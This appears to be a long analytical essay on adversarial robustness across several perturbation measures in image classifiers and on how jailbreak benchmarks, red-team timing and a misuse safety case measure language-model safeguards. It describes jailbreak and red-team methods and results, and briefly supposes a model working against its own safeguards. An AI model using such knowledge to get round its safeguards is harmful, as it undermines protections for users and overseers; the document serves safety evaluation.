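For an image of four numbers, the change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an ℓ∞ size of 0.4, an ℓ2 size of 0.5 and an ℓ1 size of 0.7. A change's ℓ∞ size is never larger than its ℓ2 size, which is never larger than its ℓ1 size. A classifier that withstands every change up to 0.03 in ℓ∞ therefore also withstands every change up to 0.03 in ℓ2 or ℓ1. But researchers set much higher limits for ℓ2 and ℓ1. Typical limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and with these limits none of the three sets of allowed changes contains another.

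| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ (limit 0.03) | ℓ2 (limit 0.5) | ℓ1 (limit 12) | Allowed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.2 | ℓ∞ only |
| One number by 0.3, the rest by 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 21.8 | ℓ2 only |
| Twelve numbers by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |

An envelope would require a much larger limit than usual here. To cover the last row with an ℓ∞ limit, researchers would have to raise it to 1, which would let the attacker swap the image for any other. An ℓ2 limit of 3.46, about seven times the usual one, would cover all three sets.

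All three measures also miss changes that people would consider trivial. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters how it looks, but it can change most of the numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a distance limit is a threat model and not a complete theory of what looks similar. Even so, classifiers are often trained and ranked against the same limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 21 robust classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Four had been trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, or about 0.016, and the other 17 came from a public leaderboard that ranks models against the same threat.

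### A proof that one defence can undo another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one classifier can resist several kinds of perturbation at once. They began with an artificial problem in which a classifier has to guess a label y from d + 1 numbers. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the others follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

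Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. One weak number on its own is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign about 98 per cent of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 2η, or 0.04, can shift the mean of the weak numbers from +0.02 to −0.02, so that their sum points to the wrong label, but can barely change x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 into −1, but cannot shift every weak number by 0.04, because that would take a total change of 400. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that relies on the sum of the weak numbers resists the ℓ1 attacker.

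Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this problem can do better than guessing, on average, against the two attackers. The argument is short:

1. Take an example with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker change it. Now x₀ still points to +1 and the weak numbers point to −1.
2. Take an example with label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker change it. Now x₀ points to +1 and the weak numbers still point to −1.
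3. The two altered examples follow exactly the same distribution, so the classifier cannot tell them apart, although the correct answers are opposite.

Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an example, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse kind, where x₀ points to −1 and the weak numbers to +1. Then

accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack = ½(1 + a − b),

accuracy against the ℓ1 attack = ½(1 + b − a).

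These two accuracies add up to 1, so raising accuracy against one attack lowers it by the same amount against the other. The attackers may have better options within their limits, so the true accuracies may be lower than these but not higher.

The paper also proves a nearly as strict result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. A shift can move x₀, the one number that resists ℓ∞ noise, to an unexpected place in the image. The classifier can avoid errors from this by ignoring every position x₀ might occupy (49 of them for shifts of up to three pixels), but it then can't use x₀ to withstand ℓ∞ noise.

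Ground anchors could resolve the similar conflict over the tank, but the theorem implies that no classifier can resolve the conflict for that data. Real images are much more complicated, however, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that simple distributions like theirs do not necessarily show that adversarial inputs are inevitable in practice.

### Digits and photographs

Tramèr and Boneh then tested real classifiers, using adversarial training. For each training image, the programmer runs an attack to find a harmful change within the limit and trains the model on the altered image. To defend against several kinds of change, they trained either on the results of all the attacks or on only the most damaging one for each image.

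The table gives the results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 test images that the model still labelled correctly under the worst attack tried. An image counts in the last column only if the model labelled it correctly under all three kinds of change.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ (limit 0.3) | ℓ1 (limit 10) | ℓ2 (limit 2) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
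| Nothing | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All attacks on each image | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Worst attack on each image | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Someone who tested only ℓ∞ changes would report 91 per cent accuracy for a model that does no better against ℓ1 changes than an undefended model. The two models trained against every type of change scored about 50 per cent. If one model could do as well against each type of change as the model trained only against that type, and its failures overlapped as much as possible, it would score 71.8 per cent.

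Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because attack programs can't get useful information from its gradient. The gradient shows how the model's error responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and most attacks follow it. The ℓ∞ model had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, and most pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ1 attacker can fool the model by raising a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient doesn't show which pixels to choose while their values are below that threshold. Tramèr and Boneh measured an accuracy of 66.9 per cent with their own gradient-based ℓ1 attack, which fell to 12.1 per cent when they added attacks that don't use gradients. The models trained on all three attacks had also learned to ignore low pixel values.

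The search for the worst input can fail for one kind of perturbation and work well for another, even with the same software and number of steps. Similarly, a red team that spends equal time on two harms could find the worst cases of one and miss those of the other.

On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was milder. With limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2,000/255 for ℓ1, the best combined model withstood both kinds of change on 61.1 per cent of images, compared with at most 66.2 per cent if there were no trade-off. On most images, the model withstood either every attack or none. The failures overlapped, as they did in the second reactor simulation, and accuracy against all the attacks combined stayed close to the lowest accuracy against any one of them.

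### Attackers who mix two kinds of change

A model that withstands each kind of change separately may still fail against a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of another, for example by rotating the image half as far and adding half as much noise as the full budgets allow.

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise does not help the attacker against a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. If one pure attack lowers the score by 10 and the other by 6, an even mixture lowers it by at most 8. Neural networks behave almost linearly near a given image, and on CIFAR-10 the mixture reduced accuracy only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh consider this result consistent with the theory.

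Rotation doesn't simply add to the pixel values, so the argument no longer applies. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on MNIST. Nobody has a list of combined image changes comparable to the load combinations in ASCE 7.

### Training against the union

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replied that the earlier training methods were partly to blame. Those methods ran three separate attacks, each confined to its own set, and Maini and colleagues combined them into one. At each step, their program tries a move suited to each of the three measures, pulls each result back inside that measure's limit and keeps the one that increases the model's error the most. The next step starts from that result, so a single attack can switch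 between measures.

Their results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Trained against | ℓ∞ (limit 0.03) | ℓ2 (limit 0.5) | ℓ1 (limit 12) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three separate attacks | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Combined attack | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

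The new model scored less than 3 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ and 37 points higher on ℓ1. On this data, a good search over the union removed most of the conflict between the measures, but more than half of the images still fail.

On MNIST, training with the combined attack gave 58.4 per cent accuracy against all three kinds of change, compared with 42.1 per cent for the best older method in the same tests. Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4 per cent with the same limits. The two groups used different networks and attacks, so the real improvement may be nearer to 6 points than to 16. The new method was also easier to tune, exceeding 50 per cent accuracy in about 40 per cent of training runs, whereas training on the worst of three separate attacks exceeded 40 per cent accuracy in only a tenth of configurations.

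Training against one measure can also help with the others. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ training flattens the boundary between labels, so the most harmful changes under the three measures point in more similar directions. Models trained this way still withstood all three on only 15 to 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Adding suitably shaped random noise during training raised this by 14 to 20 percentage points. The noise lengthened training by about a tenth, while the method of Maini and colleagues took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

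### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods have made progress but haven't solved the problem. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, and on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Its method withstood all three measures on 18.2 per cent of CIFAR-100 images and 39.7 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 15.9 and 37.5 for the better of two older methods. These tasks are harder than CIFAR-10, so the figures don't mean the field has gone backwards. On CIFAR-10, *S2O* (2026) adds a new training term to an existing method and claims the best combined accuracy at two sets of limits.

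Tramèr and Boneh warned that an ensemble of two specialists may resist neither kind of perturbation. Zhang and Wang's system contains several specialists, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each image. An attacker can therefore use ℓ∞ noise to steer an image to the ℓ1 expert and fool that expert. To limit this risk, Zhang and Wang admitted only experts whose weakest result was within 2 percentage points of the best available.

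With this tolerance relaxed to 10 points, the ImageNet model did better on unaltered images and on all three standard attacks. For example, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 42.0 to 47.5 per cent. But its accuracy against the attack through the router fell from 38.2 to 15.7 per cent. In a safety case that listed only the standard tests, the change would have counted as an improvement.

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) considered 21 attacks, including changes limited by each of the three distance measures and visual distortions such as simulated snow, fog, blur and image compression. They started with a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes, trained it briefly against one attack at a time and measured how its resistance to the others changed. The losses in resistance outweighed the gains. Training against distance-limited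 changes helped with most of the visual distortions, but training against most of the distortions tended to weaken the model against distance-limited changes.

Training on a carefully chosen mixture of all 21 attacks worked much better. Average accuracy rose from 31.1 to 52.9 per cent against the three distance measures, and from 35.9 to 50.7 per cent against the other 18 attacks. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the strength of the visual distortions so that the original model would mostly score between 20 and 60 per cent on them, and the 35.9 therefore reflects that choice as much as the model. These figures are also averages over attacks, and accuracy would be lower against an attacker who could pick the worst of the 21 for each image.

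None of this shows how such a model would perform against a 22nd attack that nobody had thought of. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) ran a milder test, using a natural distortion at higher severity levels than the classifiers had been trained on. For snow on pictures of traffic signs, all the classifiers did about equally well at level 2. At level 5, the paper's proposed method beat ordinary training by nearly 15 per cent on average, a difference that testing only up to level 2 would not have revealed.

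### Floors and classifiers

These experiments make it possible to say more exactly how an adversarial input differs from a physical load.

Engineers can often rank loads by severity for a given failure mode. For example, a weight of 120 units is worse for a floor than one of 100. Attacker budgets have a similar order, but the size of an individual change is a poor guide to the harm it does. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, with 10,000 weak numbers, the sum that reveals the label is typically about 200. If an attacker moves every weak number by 0.04, the sum typically moves by about 4 when the directions are random, but by 400 when they all point the wrong way, which changes its sign. Both changes have the same size under all three measures.

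A floor that holds 100 units and 120 units will normally hold 110, so an engineer can reason from a few tested loads to the loads between them. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST model was far less regular. Its response to a brighter pixel was flat up to 0.3 and then jumped, so tests at 0.1 and 0.2 would not have revealed the jump. Structures can be irregular too, like the sloshing tank and the tower in Los Angeles, so the difference is one of degree. The flattening that Patil and colleagues measured suggests that training can reduce it.

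Hardening a building against one load can weaken it against another. An engineer can predict this because the weight of any ballast appears in both calculations with opposite signs, whereas Wang and colleagues had to train a model against each attack to discover the side effects. An engineer can also add a separate part, such as an anchor, that acts only when needed. Zhang and Wang tried to do the same with their experts, but the router that activates them gave the attacker a new target.

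The last difference is that a designer can calculate a beam's strength from its dimensions and from tests on the material, whereas a classifier's accuracy figures measure its performance only against attacks that someone has tried.

For some classifiers, however, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label. If the correct label leads the runner-up by 0.6 points, and the gap can shrink by at most 2 points per unit of change to the image, then no change smaller than 0.3 units can alter the label, whatever the attack. This guarantee is in one respect firmer than a beam calculation, which allows for some chance that the steel is weaker than expected.

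A provable guarantee covers only its own distance measure and limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, a guarantee up to 0.5 in ℓ2 implies one up to 0.5 in ℓ1, where the usual limit is 12, and up to only about 0.009 in ℓ∞. Maini and colleagues noted that most work on provable defences dealt with one kind of change at a time, although Croce and Hein had proposed a defence in 2019 for the whole family of distance measures that includes these three. Tramèr and Boneh considered the provable bounds of the time much weaker than the results of adversarial training, and thought that covering several kinds of change would probably widen the gap.

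### Is safety engineering the wrong model?

Some researchers want AI developers to borrow more from older industries. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) examines whether the popular idea of "guardrails" for AI is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

A critic could reply that safety engineering is a poor model for adversarial problems. Aircraft and reactors are hard to make safe because they have so many parts. Engineers understand the parts and can test them, so most of the work is managing how they interact. An AI system may be simpler, just one model with a few tools, but nobody understands the inside of the model nearly as well. The danger also comes from people, or the model itself, working against the safeguards. On this view, even computer security is a doubtful guide because it too is largely about managing complexity,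 and protection against disloyal employees may be a closer match.

Nuclear regulators already plan for attackers, so the presence of an adversary does not settle the question. But planners understand how fences and guards work, so the opacity of learned systems seems the more serious part of the objection. The MNIST model appeared to resist ℓ1 changes because of a threshold that no one had designed, and Tramèr and Boneh found this explanation only after inspecting the network's first layer.

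Defenders of safety cases can answer that the ignorance may be temporary, because alignment research aims to produce systems that developers need not treat as adversaries. They can also argue that the burden of proof is on the company, so if it cannot make an adequate argument for a powerful model, that is a reason to delay the release rather than drop the requirement. This answer assumes that a regulator, or the company's own management, would reject a weak case even when competitors are pressing ahead.

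## Language-model safeguards: one set of attacks measured across many hazards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past those refusals. The image experiments used several kinds of attack and measured one failure, a wrong label, whereas tests of language models often use one set of attacks to try to elicit many kinds of harm. A safety case that relied on such a test would use the same threat load for every kind of harm.

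*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run for MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The test measured how often eight models gave unsafe answers in eleven hazard categories, first without attacks and then with them.

### Eight models, eleven hazards

Maple and colleagues picked 24 requests for each hazard, 264 in all, and sent them unchanged to eight models whose weights are public. Three of the models have at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and five are larger. They then altered the requests with known attacks and sent them again, always as a single message. The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and fall into eight categories. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but left one attack and its category out of the results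 because of a limitation in their automated judge.

The judge is a group of language models that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. An answer counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale, except for privacy and sexual content, where only enablement counts.

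The benchmark leaves out MLCommons's twelfth hazard, specialised advice. The MLCommons standard allows a model to give medical or legal advice if it adds a disclaimer. Anyone who attacks a model to remove the disclaimer already intends to ignore it. The person at risk is a user who trusts the answer, so attacks are the wrong threat load for this harm.

Before the test, Maple and colleagues tuned the attacks on about 15 other requests, roughly one per hazard, and kept the settings that succeeded most often against three models. They therefore searched for the worst case once for all hazards together. The settings that work best on average may be far from the best for a particular hazard.

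### What the attacks did to each hazard

The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge called unsafe, starting with the hazard that had the lowest rate without attacks.

| Hazard | Without attacks | With attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | +9.57 |
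| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 11.08 | 18.65 | +7.57 |

Ranking the hazards by their rates without attacks poorly predicts their ranking with attacks. Sexual content falls from first to seventh, while indiscriminate weapons rises from tenth to sixth. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only eleven hazards, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks had the most effect where models normally refuse most, because there were more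 refusals to overcome.

The attacks raise the rate by an average of 7.57 percentage points, which is too small a margin for seven of the eleven hazards. A developer who saved work by adding this average to each hazard's normal rate would predict a rate of about 9 per cent for violent crimes, when the measured rate under attack is 16.67 per cent.

The developer also cannot treat the rate of unsafe answers under attack as an upper limit. For sexual content, plain requests produced more unsafe answers than the attacks did on average, so the attack average understated the risk from even the mildest threat in scope. The developer can easily fix this particular problem by counting the plain request as one of the attacks and using whichever result is worse.

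Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers overall under attack. Maple and colleagues list one possible reason as the models detecting attacked prompts by their form and refusing them. The models may also have failed to follow the altered prompts, or the judge may have failed to interpret some of the answers. To see how detection could have this effect, suppose a model detects and refuses four out of five attacked prompts but gives an unsafe answer to the fifth, whatever its subject. Its unsafe rate under attack is then 20 per cent for every hazard, which is a rise for a hazard that started at 2 per cent and a fall for one that started at 30.

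### Averages, noise and grading errors

Every figure in the table is an average over eleven attacks, but a real attacker would use the best one. Across all hazards, the most successful category of attack produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time, and four other categories did so between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent of the time. The benchmark does not report results for each attack on each hazard. The strongest attack on sexual content may well have produced unsafe answers more often than the plain request, even though the average attack did not.

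The figures are also averages over eight models. The unsafe rate rose by about 21 points for the three smaller models and by 7.57 points overall, so the five larger models must have stayed about level on average. Most of the increase in the table therefore comes from the smaller models, and a developer of a large model can't assume that it applies to theirs. MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard until it can publish them with margins of error.

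Sampling noise could explain the fall for sexual content. Each rate without attacks rests on 192 answers (24 requests to eight models), so a change of 2.64 points amounts to about five answers. The standard error of the unattacked rate would be about 2.9 points if the answers were independent, and it is probably larger because all eight models answered the same 24 requests. The data are therefore compatible with no change or a small rise. But noise is unlikely to explain why violent crimes and sexual content responded so differently. Their changes differ by nearly 18 points, which is about five standard errors if the answers are treated as independent. The difference would still be notable if the true error were twice as large.

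Grading error is harder to rule out. Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels for 859 answers. The judge marked 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and largely agreed on the final verdict, but only one person labelled each of the rest.

Those error rates can't be used to correct the table. If the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers in the benchmark itself, every hazard would have scored at least 37.9 per cent, even with perfectly safe models, but the highest recorded rate is 22.66 per cent. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the check, where the answers came from only 15 requests and may have been harder to grade. The size of the difference is unknown and may vary by hazard.

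If the judge wrongly flagged a fixed share of strange-looking answers, whatever their subject, the lowest rates would rise most and the rates for all the hazards would move closer together, much as they do in the table. The increases for violent crimes and weapons could therefore be partly due to false alarms. But three models scored better under attack than without it, so false alarms cannot have been common for every model. The scoring rule may also matter, because an answer that plays along with a request but contains nothing useful counts as unsafe for violent crimes and not for privacy or sexual content, which had two of the three smallest changes.

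The benchmark also has two smaller faults. One model had helped to generate one of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. The requests are also not a random sample, because reviewers chose them from prompts that most models in a preliminary test had handled safely and at least two had not. These doubts count against reusing the same attacks across hazards in a safety case, because the developer has to show that the shared attacks bound every hazard, and the benchmark does not show this.

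### What counts as a success

The usual measure, attack success rate, depends heavily on the grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests and three graders. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7 per cent according to a trained classifier, and 2.7 per cent according to a language model that also considers how specific and convincing the answer is. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two graders and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

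No grader was consistently the strictest. Another attack scored zero with the trained classifier and 37.3 per cent with the language model. If the choice of grader can change the ranking of attacks, it could plausibly change the ranking of hazards too. Hate speech is harmful as text, whereas a weapon recipe is harmful only if it works, so a grader may be good at spotting one and not the other.

The number of attempts matters as well. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on one of the models, one attack succeeded on 32 per cent of requests and another on 64 per cent. After they changed how many attempts each attack got and how it used them, the first attack's success rate rose to 66 per cent and the second's fell to 16 per cent.

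They then sent each of the 50 requests to a model 100 times with no attack. The language-model grader had flagged no unsafe answers when the model answered each request once, but with 100 answers per request it flagged at least one for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42 per cent. They do not claim that any of these differences are statistically significant, and nobody had validated the grader for this use.

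The chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, as it does when an applicant repeats a failed reactor analysis. Suppose that a model gives an unsafe answer to a weapons request 2 per cent of the time and to a request for sexual content 20 per cent of the time. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 33 per cent for weapons and 99 per cent for sexual content. After 100 attempts, the chances are 87 per cent and almost 100 per cent, so the tenfold difference on a single attempt has shrunk to a ratio of about 1.15.

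The number of attempts is part of the attacker budget and can differ between harms. Someone who wants a weapon may keep trying for weeks, while someone who is curious may ask only once. A test that allows one attempt per prompt therefore understates the threat most for harms that attract persistent people. Tests with a fixed set of attacks also understate what attackers achieve when they adapt to the defence, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

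### Ten minutes or five hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lets experts search for new attacks instead of using a fixed list, and records how long they take. The experts' goal is a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that on one model, finding one took the institute's team about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He calls time a rough measure, but a 30-fold difference on the same model is hard to dismiss.

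The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives two reasons for such differences. Companies build some safeguards, such as additional models that monitor conversations, to catch only one category of request. Companies can also block a subject more easily when it has few legitimate uses, because doing so annoys fewer honest users. For example, many people have a good reason to ask about computer security, but few need help with a pathogen.

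Safeguards have improved unevenly for the same reasons. The institute needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. It saw much less improvement outside biology and has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

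In the notation for site security, each harm here has its own defences d and its own worst attack. If a safety case assumes an attacker with one hour of expert time, the biological safeguards in Davies's example would hold and the others would fail, so the developer cannot apply the result for biology to the other harms. The developer could instead claim ten minutes of resistance for every harm. That would be conservative, but it would give no credit for the extra protection against biological misuse, where the developer needs it most.

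### The same attack under different instructions

Even for one harm and one attack, the result can depend on what the model has read beforehand. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about its role and tone. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and changed only this prompt. They tested three attacks on seven small open models, the newest from 2024, using five ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety as system prompts.

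In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than with no system prompt. The largest increase in success rate was from 2 to 58 per cent. The same personality left another attack on the same model at 16 per cent. In a different combination, a personality cut the success rate from 54 to 2 per cent. No personality was the worst in every case, so a developer cannot pick one as the bounding load.

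Job descriptions had a similar effect. On one model, the attack succeeded 14 per cent of the time by default and from 4 to 64 per cent of the time under 15 role prompts shared by real users. Without an attack, every model refused every request under all the personalities, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have seen no difference between them. If customers can write their own system prompts, those prompts belong in the safety case, and a test with the default settings covers only one of them.

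Park and colleagues also compared types of harm, using 520 requests, one attack and one model from 2023. They measured the share of requests that the model refused both by default and under every personality. This was 67 per cent for terrorist content and 60 per cent for requests that endangered children, but only 12 per cent for malicious software. The first two figures come from just 12 and 10 requests. With 8 refusals out of 12, the true share for terrorist content could be from about 35 to 90 per cent, which is still well above the figure for malicious software.

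## A misuse safety case: what changes when a second harm is added

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects how long a jailbreak takes to find with how much harm the model will do, which a developer can't work out from the time alone. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that runs on the developer's own servers and, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

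Clymer and colleagues leave the harm unspecified and suggest measuring it in annual deaths or money. But they mention "PPP synthesis" in their list of inputs, and some of their evidence is about "pathogen development", so they probably had a biological weapon in mind. Several of their assumptions suit that kind of harm better than other kinds.

The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safety case also claims that the assistant can push this class of risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway. Adding a second serious pathway to the class would make that claim false. If the developer instead puts the second pathway in its own class, the claim stays true, but the safety case doesn't cover the new harm.

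### How long evasion takes

The assistant's safeguards are refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and a cash reward for people who report jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

To test these safeguards, experts on the harm write a set of requests that covers each stage of the pathway. Red-teamers then try to get answers. They may reword the requests, take them in any order and use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have lost one, the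 developer adds the time needed to replace it, which a separate team measures.

The requests depend on the harm, and so do some less visible assumptions. An answer that scores 0.5 may leave a novice stuck and still give an expert the one fact they lacked. Clymer and colleagues dismiss the possibility that someone has poisoned the training data, because nobody who might do that would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. This argument is weaker for hacking, where a hostile state could have both the skill and the motive. They also dismiss rare misbehaviour by the model, partly because the assistant can't cause the harm on its own, which may not be true of hacking.

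The patching schedule also depends on the harm. In the test, the developer patches after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. With only daily patches, a red-teamer with a good jailbreak could work through all the requests before the next patch, whereas the experts in the example judge that real novices can't use more than three answers a day. The rule is fair for a slow project. But if an attacker needs five answers in one afternoon, it makes the safeguards look too strong, because the red-teamer has to find a second jailbreak and the real attacker does not.

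### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues turn the red team's results into expected harm with an "uplift model". In slightly simplified notation, the expected harm per year is

a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards and for the assistant with them. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm without any assistant. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

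Safeguards enter only through the time they cost:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests adds E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

Experts on the harm have to estimate a, D, f and the curve for success without the assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p_pre and Q. Only E comes from the red team, so most of the inputs don't depend on the safeguards and would change with the harm even if the safeguards were equally strong against every harm.

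Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say some are false, though they believe all can be made conservative. One is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes two threats that violate this assumption. In one, small groups use AI to increase the impact of an otherwise weak chemical or biological attack, which raises D. In the other, criminals use AI to run scams on a much larger scale, which raises a. The uplift model keeps a and D the same with and without the assistant, so it would not count this extra harm.

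### The threshold and the month after release

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps testing afterwards because far more people will be looking for jailbreaks. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices still needed time to do the work. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats to future work and concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do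 serious damage.

### A second harm, with invented numbers

Now suppose the developer wants the safety case to cover two harms. Harm A takes many answers to carry out and attracts novices, while harm B takes only five and attracts experts. The threshold for each harm is $100 million of added damage a year. All the numbers here are invented.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that an attacker who completes the work has a fixed chance of success and one who gives up has none. For either harm, a jailbreak takes two days to find and works for one day before the developer patches it. The novice works for 30 days and so needs 30 jailbreaks, which take 60 days to find, while the expert needs only one jailbreak.

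| Input | Harm A (novices) | Harm B (experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 40 | 10 |
| Answers needed | 90, at 3 a day | 5, in one day |
| Days needed without the assistant | 180 | 60 |
| Days needed with the unprotected assistant | 30 | 1 |
| Extra days to evade safeguards | 60 | 2 |
| Share who persist without the assistant | 1% | 20% |
| Share who persist with the unprotected assistant | 50% | 100% |
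| Share who persist with the safeguarded assistant | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of success after finishing | 2% | 30% |
| Damage per success | $1,000 million | $100 million |

For harm A, the expected damage is $8 million a year without the assistant, $400 million with the unprotected assistant and $80 million with the safeguarded one. The uplift is $72 million, so harm A passes. For harm B, the figures are $60 million, $300 million and $270 million. The uplift is $210 million, more than twice the limit, even though a successful attack does only a tenth as much damage as in harm A.

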